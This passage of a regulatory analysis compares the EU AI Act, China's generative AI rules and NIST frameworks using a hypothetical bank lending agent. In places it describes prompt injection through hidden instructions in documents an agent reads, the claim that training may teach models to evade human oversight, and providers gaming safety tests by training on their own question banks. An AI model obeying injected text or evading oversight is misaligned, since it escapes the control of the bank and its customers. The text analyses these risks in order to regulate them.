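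The Act doesn't define a safe state. Suppose an employee presses the stop button after the agent has concluded a loan agreement but before it has paid the customer. An immediate halt leaves the customer with a contract and no money, while letting the agent finish may result in the payment the employee wanted to prevent. Article 14 also doesn't set a time limit for the halt or specify whether the stop function must work outside the model. A bank could use ordinary software to cut off the agent's access to its tools, or it could send the model a message telling it to stop. Only cutting off access is a deterministic control, and it seems to be the only option the bank could safely rely on to meet the requirement for a procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt".

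Article 14(5), on remote biometric identification, comes closest to requiring a runtime guarantee. The deployer may not act or make a decision on the basis of a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule applies to every decision and is not qualified by the word "appropriate". However, it has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are probably among the main users of these systems, so the exception could be wide.

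Article 14(5) also helps interpret the rest. It requires human approval before each decision based on a biometric match, which shows that the legislators knew how to impose such a requirement but did not impose it on loan decisions.

### Who checks the lending agent

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets these requirements, and the provider must complete it before the system goes on the market or into service. Article 43 provides different routes:

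| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment and most other listed uses | The provider, by internal control |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied the relevant EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, if those standards don't exist or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

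A notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved to do such assessments, examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The lending agent does not need this outside assessment. The bank draws up the documentation, concludes that its own residual risk is acceptable, and signs a declaration that the system conforms. The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring and the other listed uses, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

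National authorities can check compliance afterwards. If they make a reasoned request, the provider must give them the documentation needed to demonstrate conformity and access to the logs it controls. Nannini and colleagues add that authorities can obtain source code in some circumstances. Outsiders might therefore not examine the bank's risk analysis until customers complain.

The duties continue once the agent is running. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews experience from the system's use to find out whether it needs correction. A provider that has reason to think its system no longer conforms to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk,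 as the Act defines that term, must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The duty to suspend use therefore depends on somebody noticing the problem.

A bank can meet the deployer's monitoring duty, and most of the provider's quality management duty, by following the governance rules in financial services law. This does not apply to the Article 9 risk process, the provider's post-market monitoring or the reporting of serious incidents.

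### The unfinished standards

The Act leaves much of the meaning of words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European Commission requests from CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, has its reference published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use one has to argue its case directly from the wording of the Act.

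By late 2026, the Official Journal had published the reference to only one of the main standards, EN 18286 on quality management. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity as still under development. DIN, the German standards institute, took comments on the human oversight draft until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

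| Subject | Standard | Main article | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Published, with its reference in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Draft, sent out for comment in 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026; publication expected in May 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | Draft, sent out for comment in 2026 |
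| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026; publication expected in January 2027 |

The bank needs the finished standard less than any of the others, because financial governance rules already cover most of its duty to have a quality management system.

The standards bodies have tried to speed up the rest. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result in the enquiry, or comment stage, with any comments left for the next version. The accelerated process also uses a smaller drafting group for the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Nannini and colleagues mention more than 400 requests for reconsideration of the risk management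 draft alone. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about the whole process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The standards probably won't turn the Act into a set of hard limits, even when they are complete. Like the drafts on risk management and logging, the draft cybersecurity standard, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, leaves many decisions to the provider. It offers no "guarantees against all possible attacks". Where a particular technique is not reasonably attainable, it lets the provider use another measure and justify the choice in the documentation. A bank that follows these drafts will document its process much better, but it will still set many of its own thresholds.

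### Whether an agent that drifts can comply

Nannini and colleagues reach a far stricter conclusion from the same Act. They argue that a high-risk agent with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet its requirements at all. By drift they mean changes in what an agent does while it is in use, even though nobody has released a new version. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider must show, before a high-risk system goes on the market, that it meets the requirements.
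2. This assessment covers the behaviour that the provider foresaw, tested and documented. An unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose is a "substantial modification", and the system then needs a new assessment.
3. An agent's behaviour can change in unforeseen ways during use.
4. If the provider can't detect and describe such changes, it can't tell whether the agent is still within the limits of the assessment.
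5. A provider that can't tell this can't show that the agent meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring.
6. The provider therefore may not place the agent on the EU market.

Much depends on which changes count as substantial modifications. Choosing among documented tools, using information from the current conversation and retrieving documents are ordinary behaviour that a provider can test beforehand. Updating the model's weights from customer data may count as a substantial modification, unless the provider planned for this in the first assessment. The hardest cases are those that Nannini and colleagues call emergent, such as an agent discovering new ways to combine its tools or building up a memory across conversations that gradually alters what it does.

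Suppose the lending agent keeps notes on past cases, and its approval rate falls from 66% to 60% over six months. The applicants may have changed, or the agent's accumulated notes may have made it less likely to approve people who work for a certain employer. If the bank has overwritten the old notes, it can't check by rerunning last winter's applications with the notes the agent had then. Nannini and colleagues therefore recommend that providers regularly save versions of an agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and set limits beyond which a change triggers a review.

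The first two premises follow the Act closely. Article 43 also lets a provider avoid a new assessment for some changes to a system that continues to learn, because changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A bank could limit what the agent may store and test the agent with a range of possible memories.

The third premise is factually plausible. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that measured several forms of drift in multi-agent systems and found that they don't develop linearly. The legal side is less certain. The Act defines a substantial modification as "a change to an AI system", and a bank could object that its system is the same as before and only the customers are different. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that the concept comes from older EU product law, which was designed for separate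 events such as software updates. They call the mismatch with continuously adapting agents the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

I would put most weight on the fifth premise.

A provider that can't tell whether its system has drifted fails to comply for that reason only if the Act requires it to be able to tell. Article 12 comes close to imposing this duty by requiring logging that enables the recording of events relevant to identifying situations that may result in a substantial modification. The provider must also be able to demonstrate conformity when an authority requests it, so ignorance is no defence. But Article 12 requires only an appropriate degree of traceability, Article 15 an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 9 an acceptable residual risk, so a provider that detects most but not all drift may satisfy all three.

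So the conclusion is persuasive for an agent whose drift cannot be traced at all, but few banks would describe their agent that way. For other agents, the dispute is about how much traceability is enough, and neither the Act nor the draft standards give a figure. Nannini and colleagues also describe the requirements as "already binding" and present their conclusion as current law. But when they wrote in April 2026, the high-risk duties were still months from taking effect, and for the lending agent they are now due to take effect in December 2027.

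Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks, and that these assumptions become brittle for agents. Nannini and colleagues, who observe a similar mismatch, conclude that some agents fail the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude instead that the Act is poorly suited to governing agents, and they warn that providers' wide discretion and industry's role in writing standards could dilute its constraints. If they are right, a bank whose agent drifts is more likely to pass its self-assessment than to be shut out of the market.

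### Limits outside the model, and evidence for each action

Nannini and colleagues also argue that Article 15 requires providers to limit an agent's privileges outside the model, which is a deterministic control. The article requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. An instruction in a prompt is not a reliable defence, because an attacker may be able to get the model to ignore it, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads. An agent that summarises emails should therefore have a connection that can only read them, so that it can't send or delete anything, whatever its prompt contains.

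This is good engineering, and the tests of agents with and without gates support it, but it goes beyond the wording of Article 15, which mentions neither privileges nor where a control must be placed. The Article requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". An authority could well decide that only an external limit is appropriate for an agent that handles money, but that would be a judgement about the particular case.

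The cybersecurity duty also concerns attackers. If the lending agent misreads a figure and sends too much money without outside interference, the softer requirement to be as resilient as possible to errors applies instead. An external limit doesn't stop harm within the agent's permissions. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and others which found that current defences do not prevent agents from doing damage with access they legitimately hold.

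Nannini and colleagues argue that training may teach a model to evade human oversight, so a provider can't rely on instructions and needs constraints outside the model. In a footnote, they argue that a provider can meet the oversight requirements only with a system that routes every proposed action to a suitable level of oversight and records it from the proposal through the human decision to the result. Without such a system, in their view, the provider can't show that anyone exercised the oversight it designed.

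The text gives that interpretation limited support. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign those people. The record-keeping rules in Article 12 cover relevant events, not every action. Nannini and colleagues accept in another footnote that, outside biometric identification, whether an action needs prior approval depends on the findings of the risk process. If that process shows that an irreversible action carries an unacceptable risk without prior approval, the provider has to build in the approval. Otherwise, a later review may be enough.

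A bank might still choose to keep such records, because they would help it answer an authority's questions and because it would need much of the same information to enforce a rule that blocks payouts without an earlier identity check. But an auditor who treated a missing record of one harmless database lookup as a breach of Article 14 would be enforcing a requirement that the interpretation adds to the Act.

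### The model under the agent

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic probably trained the language model inside the bank's agent. The Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, who must give technical documentation to the firms that build on their models. The bank has to take the model's known limitations into account in its own risk process.

The Act places stricter duties on providers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, conduct adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it falls in this class.

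A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how model providers can meet these duties. Its risk measures cover a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, examines the code's commitment on who manages risk inside a company. Under this commitment, the provider must allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

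These requirements are almost purely management-based, and they apply to the model provider's organisation, not the bank's payment system. Gardhouse and colleagues say the code contains extensive measures against misuse, which they think the Act itself barely covers. The Commission has also begun questioning the companies, and in November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

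The bank's more immediate problem is that the model's provider may replace or update the model while the lending agent is in service. The new version could score well on general tests and still treat loan applicants differently than the old version did. The bank needs a new conformity assessment if the update affects the agent's compliance and the bank didn't plan for it in the original assessment. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A sensible bank would use that agreement to secure advance notice of model changes and enough time to repeat its tests.

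## China's generative AI measures and their numerical tests

The EU AI Act lets a bank choose its own thresholds for accuracy and acceptable risk. China has published fixed numbers for a narrower problem. Its rules cover generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content), and a technical standard sets a pass mark for a model's answers. These numbers suit the lending agent's chat much better than its payout because they measure what a model writes, not what an agent does.

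### What the 2023 measures require

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English translation titled *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

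The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They don't apply to a company that develops or uses the technology without offering it to the public. If a bank offered the lending agent to customers in China, the Measures would cover the agent's chat with them. They would not cover an agent that the bank's accounts department used to read invoices and pay suppliers, even if it paid out large sums.

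The duties on content, set out in Article 4, vary in strength. Some prohibit content outright, for example if it incites subversion, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. Others require only "effective measures", for example to prevent discrimination or to make the output more accurate and reliable. A chatbot that misquotes an interest rate probably falls under the weaker duty on accuracy, unless the authorities treat the mistake as false and harmful information.

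The duties on training data are similar. Providers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to improve the data's quality. A bank that wanted to train its model on past conversations with customers would first need consent or another legal basis for using any personal information in them.

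Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating or transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. If it discovers a user exploiting the service for illegal activities, it must respond with measures such as a warning, restricted functions or suspension, keep the relevant records, and report the user. These duties begin with discovery, so Article 14 doesn't require a control that blocks illegal content before anyone sees it. It also doesn't specify how the provider must stop the content. A bank could immediately block a particular reply with ordinary software, while retraining the model would take longer and might not work.

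Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures don't define that phrase. It clearly covers a general chatbot that discusses the news, but it may not cover a bank's chatbot that discusses only loans, in which case the bank would have to obey the content rules but not file. Article 17 doesn't specify when providers must file, but in practice they file before launching a service to the public.

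Penalties mostly come from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue warnings, criticise the provider publicly or order corrections. If the provider refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

### How the standard turns duties into scores

The Measures don't specify how to assess a model. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, did that in TC260-003, published in February 2024. SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as the benchmark for the Article 17 assessment. Providers were to test their services against it and submit a report when they filed.

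A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers the same subjects in more detail. The "T" in its number means that it is recommended, not mandatory. However, its introduction lists supporting the filing process as one of the standard's purposes, so a provider that ignores it would be taking a considerable risk.

The standard lists 31 types of risk in generated content. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, grossly inaccurate content and content that doesn't help the user, apply to services with higher safety requirements, including financial information services. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31.

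The English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It gives these figures:

| Subject | Figure in the current standard | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | At least 90% pass, in a manual check of at least 1,000 questions and a second check of at least 1,000 by technical means | Outcome |
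| Questions the model should refuse | It refuses at least 95% of a sample of at least 300 | Outcome |
| Questions the model should answer | It refuses at most 5% of a sample of at least 300 | Outcome |
| Training data | At least 96% of 4,000 or more items pass a manual check, and at least 98% of a 10% sample pass a technical one | Outcome |
| Question bank for testing answers | At least 2,000 questions, with monthly updates | Mechanism |
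| Question banks for testing refusals | At least 500 questions to refuse and 500 to answer | Mechanism |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates | Mechanism |

The question banks are mechanisms only in the broad sense that includes prescribed steps. They test a model but don't control it while customers are using it. A provider can use the keyword list for both testing and control, since it can also screen what users type.

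Providers can't satisfy the standard simply by making a model refuse more often. A model that refused every question would meet the 95% refusal requirement but fail the other test, which allows it to refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. Those questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, along with gender, age and health.

The test requirements differ for specialised models. A bank, for example, could leave history out of the questions its loan chatbot should answer, but would then have to add history to the questions the chatbot should refuse.

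The main text of the standard contains only one of the three figures for model output, the requirement that at least 90% of generated content pass. It also requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but sets no rate for either. The refusal rates, sample sizes, question banks and keyword list are in Appendix B. The contents page of the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), marks both appendices as informative.

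The predecessor, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), used nearly the same numbers but put the refusal rates in its main text, with the word "shall". It only recommended sizes for the question banks and keyword list, and missing them did not affect a provider's overall result. The current refusal rates are formally weaker, but under Appendix B a model's output is compliant only if it meets every expected result, including those rates, so an official who follows the appendix will probably treat them as pass marks.

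### What a 90% pass rate leaves open

A pass rate of 90% applies to test questions that the provider writes to cover the 31 risks. A bank's customers rarely ask about subjects such as separatism, so the share of illegal replies in normal use should be much lower than one in ten, but the test doesn't measure it.

The score is also an average across very different risks. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each type of discrimination. In a bank of 2,000, that is 2.5% of the total, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. Suppose a model gave an unacceptable answer to every question about discrimination by sex, age and region, and a good answer to everything else. It would score about 92.5% and pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but the standard doesn't have one. (The sample adds some uncertainty too, with a margin of error of about two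 percentage points around a score of 90%.)

The tests are also limited because they cover only the model's original output, before any other processing. A bank might filter out most of the model's bad replies before customers see them, but that wouldn't improve the score. A model could also pass even if the bank's own software inserted the wrong interest rate into its replies.

In the technical check, a provider can grade answers with the same keywords and classification model it used to remove illegal material from the training data. Harmful content that contains none of the listed words may get past both steps. The manual check is the main protection against this, which is presumably why the standard requires both kinds of check.

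The failures remain unlawful even when a model passes the test, because the prohibitions in Article 4 have no 10% allowance. The provider must also deal with each piece of illegal content it discovers. The legal duty is therefore nearly absolute, even though the filing standard is written on the assumption that no provider can fully meet it with a language model.

### Compulsory mechanisms

The standard also requires providers to check user input while the service is running, using keywords, classification models or other means to detect illegal or "unhealthy" content. Keyword matching is a deterministic control, but it's easy to evade with a different spelling or a euphemism, and it may block innocent messages that contain a listed word. A classification model works better on new wordings but is a probabilistic mitigation. The standard doesn't require either to catch a particular share of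 bad messages.

Under the 2024 document, the provider had to take measures such as suspending service after a user entered this kind of material three times in a row or five times in a day. An outsider could test that rule in a few minutes. The current standard requires the provider to set and announce a limit, but lets each provider choose the number.

Some smaller rules are quite exact. Providers that train on customers' messages must let customers turn this off, and if the switch is in a menu, customers should need no more than four clicks from the main screen. The same person must not both label and review training data for the same task. At least one reviewer must approve every item of data that teaches a model to behave safely. Like the AI Act's rule on biometric matches, this requires a second person to check every item, but it applies during development rather than at runtime, such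 as when a bank pays out a loan.

The clearest mechanism-level requirement is the duty to label AI-generated content. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) has been in force since 1 September 2025. The standard is mandatory, so its number, GB 45438-2025, lacks the "T" that marks recommended standards. It covers visible labels, such as a notice beside a picture or on a chat screen, and hidden labels in a file's metadata, which is information the file carries but doesn't normally display.

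If the lending agent produced a PDF summarising a loan offer, a checker could use ordinary software to read the hidden label in the file's metadata. The label should show that AI generated the content, which provider was responsible, and the item's reference number. The checker would not need to judge the quality of the summary. The checker could also have the agent produce 50 summaries and confirm that all 50 carry the label.

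A missing label proves much less. Someone may have removed the metadata or taken a screenshot, which wouldn't carry it over. The checker can't conclude that a person wrote an unlabelled document, or that the provider broke the rule, without knowing what happened to the file after it left the provider's system. A label also doesn't show whether the interest rate in the summary is right.

### Who runs the tests

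Providers mostly carry out the safety assessment themselves, though the 2024 document also allows them to hire an outside agency. For an internal assessment, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part must sign the report. One person may sign in two of these roles.

The report gives a result for every provision, with supporting evidence. A provider that has used a different measure to achieve the same effect can explain it and supply proof. If some provisions are not met, the overall conclusion is that the requirements are "partially met", and the provider must describe how it plans to fix the measures that fell short. The document doesn't state whether the authorities should accept a filing with that conclusion. The 2025 standard drops these reporting rules and describes test methods that a provider, an outside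 agency or an official could follow.

Much of the assessment consists of reading documents. For example, to find out whether a provider looks for hidden backdoors in its model, the assessor checks for a technical plan and records of the work, but doesn't have to find a planted backdoor. The numerical tests, by contrast, require someone to run the model and count the results.

The provider also writes the questions. The standard doesn't require the authorities to supply them or keep them secret. One measure it suggests for making a model safer is to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. It doesn't require the provider to keep those questions separate from the ones in the formal assessment.

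A provider knows the questions in its test bank and can prepare for them. Suppose it trains a model on 1,600 of the 2,000 questions, and the model then gives acceptable answers to 98% of those but only 70% of the other 400. A random sample from the whole bank would produce a score of about 92.4%, so the model would pass even though it fails three in ten of the questions it wasn't trained on.

This is less blatant than Volkswagen's evasion of emissions tests, because training a model on difficult questions is a legitimate way to improve it. The training may carry over to new questions, as it did for the filter in the AgentPolicyForge tests. The monthly updates to the question bank should also help, if the new questions are different enough. But unless someone else writes the questions, a provider's score can't show whether its model has learned to avoid a risk or just learned the answers.

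Article 19 of the Interim Measures gives the authorities the power to do this. It requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and supply technical support and data. An inspector who put 300 new questions to the model above would expect about 90 bad answers, compared with about 23 if the questions came from the provider's own bank. The Measures don't say how often inspections should happen or require anyone to publish the results. CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

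### The chat and the payout

The Chinese rules apply all three kinds of requirement to the lending agent's chat. The pass rates are outcome requirements, the labels and the screening of users' messages are required mechanisms, and the duties to monitor the service and reassess it after important updates are management-based. The pass rates allow some failures, but the labelling duty applies to each item. The provider does most of the checking, and the authorities can inspect.

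The rules are weakest on the mistake that would probably matter most to a borrower, a wrong but believable interest rate. If the agent says a loan costs 6.9% a year when it costs 9.6%, the answer isn't subversive or discriminatory. It also hardly fits the standard's category for inaccuracy, which covers content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". The standard separately requires technical measures to make answers more accurate, but it sets no minimum share of correct answers, and the assessor only checks that the measures exist.

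The rules on discrimination have a similar gap. Article 4 requires effective measures against discrimination in designing algorithms and providing services, which could extend to a model that helps decide who gets a loan. The numerical test, however, covers only what the model writes, so a model could answer every question about regional prejudice acceptably and still reject too many loan applicants from one region.

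The payout is almost entirely outside these rules. The Interim Measures define generative AI by its ability to produce content, and they contain nothing on payments, permissions or the use of tools. An instruction to send 50,000 euros doesn't clearly fall under any of the 31 risks, even if the model's tool call requesting the payout counts as content because it is text. The test consists of questions and answers, without a payment system for the model to misuse.

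The standard comes closest to requiring a payment cap in its rule for important uses, which include financial information services. Providers must have protective measures "appropriate to the level of risk and the scenario". If a lending service counts as a financial information service, which the standard doesn't make clear, a payment cap would be a sensible way to comply. But the bank could propose something else, and the assessor would check its technical plan for suitable protections rather than test the system by trying to send 5,001 euros. For the payout, this is a management-based requirement much like Article 9 of the AI Act.

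The Measures require a provider to keep relevant records when it finds a user breaking the law, but do not require it to log every action. They also forbid providers to unlawfully retain inputs and usage records that identify users. A bank can still log its payouts, but it needs a lawful basis for keeping the conversations that led to them.

### What China has issued on agents

Chinese authorities have noticed the difference between AI content and AI actions. Huanqiu's commentary *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩* ("Why AI that does work needs rules", 2026) argues that an agent's errors are more serious than wrong answers because the agent has a high level of access, and gives faulty automatic trades as an example.

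The main Chinese government document on AI agents is the Implementation Opinions, which the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued on 8 May 2026. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (Xinhua, 2026) describes it as a set of guidelines. It is a policy document that sets out what officials and industry should develop, with no penalties and no compliance deadline for companies.

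China's policy framework for AI agents calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent may make alone, according to the translation in *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The framework also says that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous actions and that agents should not exceed what users have authorised.

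This could amount to a hard limit on the payout. If the bank authorises the agent to pay up to 5,000 euros, a payment of 50,000 exceeds the authorisation, and the text mentions no acceptable rate of such errors. But it isn't obvious who the user is. The principle mainly protects people from an agent signing them up for a loan they didn't want if the user is the customer, but it protects the bank's money if the user is the bank. The Opinions leave such questions to later rules.

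They also leave the design of controls and logs open. They call for "embedded rules and behavioral guardrails" without specifying whether these should be inside or outside the model. They propose exploring blockchain and related technologies to make agents' behaviour traceable in important uses. A bank could get much of that benefit from a simpler log with linked codes, like the one in VeriWeave Govern.

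Under the Opinions, regulators would decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, and would apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. Everyday uses, such as office work, would rely more on self-assessment and industry rules. Geopolitechs expects finance to be among the strictly regulated sectors, which seems likely. However, the passage on mandatory standards gives healthcare, transport, media and public security as examples, but not finance. The section on financial services mostly encourages companies to develop agents that detect fraud and predict defaults.

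TC260 has been more specific, but its documents are guidance too. On 1 July 2026 it released security guidelines for deploying and using agents. They are meant to help individuals and organisations assess, deploy, operate and retire agents securely, according to the trade group USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. The committee then consulted until 12 August on a guide to security when agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026).

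Both belong to a series of "practice guides". Another draft in the series, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), covers the security of AI applications in general. Its preface describes practice guides as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. Two large state banks, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China, helped to draft it.

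The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) took effect in October 2025 as a voluntary association standard. A guide from the AI Industry Alliance, AIIA (2026), covers agents like OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model run commands, open files and control a browser. It recommends trustworthy operation, controlled permissions and traceable risks. It also reports that companies in finance and other sectors are running trials on private, isolated networks and giving agents as few permissions as possible. External limits like these would protect the payout, but the companies have adopted them as good practice.

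None of these documents, by itself, gives a bank a legally enforceable duty to limit an agent's permissions, confirm its payments or log its actions. That may change, since the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on AI laws, as China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) notes. Testing agents may prove harder than testing chatbots. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the Chinese government research institute CAICT, warns that AI safety evaluation is becoming more difficult and that traditional security management doesn't fit AI well.

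Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts are fairly relaxed about the most extreme risks from agents because they believe people can always impose hard constraints, such as credit ceilings, access permissions and a way to shut the system down. Such constraints would probably work for the lending agent's payout, provided that every payment has to pass through them. But the existing numerical tests don't check whether a bank has installed any.

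## NIST's risk framework and its security controls

Special Publication (SP) 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, describes in detail the kind of control that would stop a payout of 50,000 euros, such as software that refuses unauthorised requests. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not describe such controls. It lists results that an organisation should work towards and leaves the organisation to decide how much risk to accept. Both documents are voluntary for a private bank, but laws and contracts can give either of them legal force.

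### Results without a pass mark

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a guide for organisations in any sector that develop or use AI. It defines risk much as the EU AI Act does.

*AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of NIST's risk framework, sorts the desired results into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and training. Map covers what the system is for and whom it could harm. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers the response to the risks found. None of the 72 subcategories in these functions sets a numerical limit, and about half involve documentation.

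Most of the subcategories are not outcome-level requirements, although NIST calls them outcomes. Under Measure 2.11, for example, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. A bank could meet this requirement with a report showing that its agent wrongly rejects a large share of applicants from one district. Measure 2.11 is management-based because it concerns the evaluation, not the rate of wrongful rejections.

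Measure 2.6 comes closer to requiring a result, because the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely. But under Map 1.5 the organisation sets that tolerance itself, and NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

Suppose the lending agent has no payment cap and sends 50,000 euros instead of 5,000 ten times a year. If the bank recovers none of the excess, it loses 450,000 euros a year. That loss would be acceptable if the bank had documented a tolerance of 500,000 euros a year for such errors, but not if its tolerance were 100,000. Even with the higher tolerance, the bank would still have to show that its agent can fail safely, which seems hard to do without a limit outside the model. But Measure 2.6 doesn't define a safe failure or require any particular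 control.

A bank can also adopt the framework without adopting Measure 2.6. NIST lets users select from the categories and says the actions "do not constitute a checklist". Measure 1.3 calls for assessments by people who weren't front-line developers of the system, but these assessors can be the bank's own employees.

Manage 2.4 is the subcategory most like a mechanism-level requirement. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. Like the stop function in Article 14 of the AI Act, it leaves the design open, so a procedure for calling an engineer might be enough. The mechanism is also used only after the system has started to go wrong.

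NIST leaves so much open because acceptable risk depends heavily on context. It adds that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because organisations can't prevent every failure and may waste resources in the attempt. This argument is more persuasive for the agent's chat than for the payout, which a simple cap can limit with little downside. NIST also tells organisations to follow any existing rules on risk tolerance in their sector, so a bank using the framework would have to obey any hard limit in financial regulation.

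In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, according to its status page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or use. This one describes risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and gives "a set of suggested actions", according to the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. One of the risks is confabulation, in which a model confidently states something false, such as the wrong interest rate. The profile doesn't set a maximum rate of confabulation, a risk that China's numerical tests largely miss. NIST is now revising the main framework.

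### Controls that name a mechanism

SP 800-53 is much older than the AI framework and has a narrower purpose. It contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements for protecting information systems and people's privacy. NIST wrote it mainly for federal agencies, though many companies use it too. A companion publication groups the security controls into low, moderate and high baselines, which are default sets based on how much harm a system's failure would do.

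| Control | What it requires | Default baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Access enforcement (AC-3) | The system enforces approved authorisations for access to information and resources | Low, moderate and high |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Users, and programs acting for them, have only the access that their tasks need | Moderate and high |
| Content of audit records (AU-3) | Each record shows what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved | Low, moderate and high |
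| Dual authorisation (AC-3(2)) | Two authorised people approve any action on a list that the organisation draws up | None |
| Reference monitor (AC-25) | A tamper-proof mechanism checks every access and is small enough to analyse and test completely | None |

The effect of access enforcement on the lending agent depends on how the bank words the authorisation. If the bank authorises the agent to use the payment tool, the system complies by allowing a request for 50,000 euros. If the bank authorises only payments of up to 5,000 euros to the account on the loan agreement, the system must refuse that request. So the catalogue requires enforcement but lets the bank set the rule. Many of the controls work this way, and some have blanks for the organisation to fill in.

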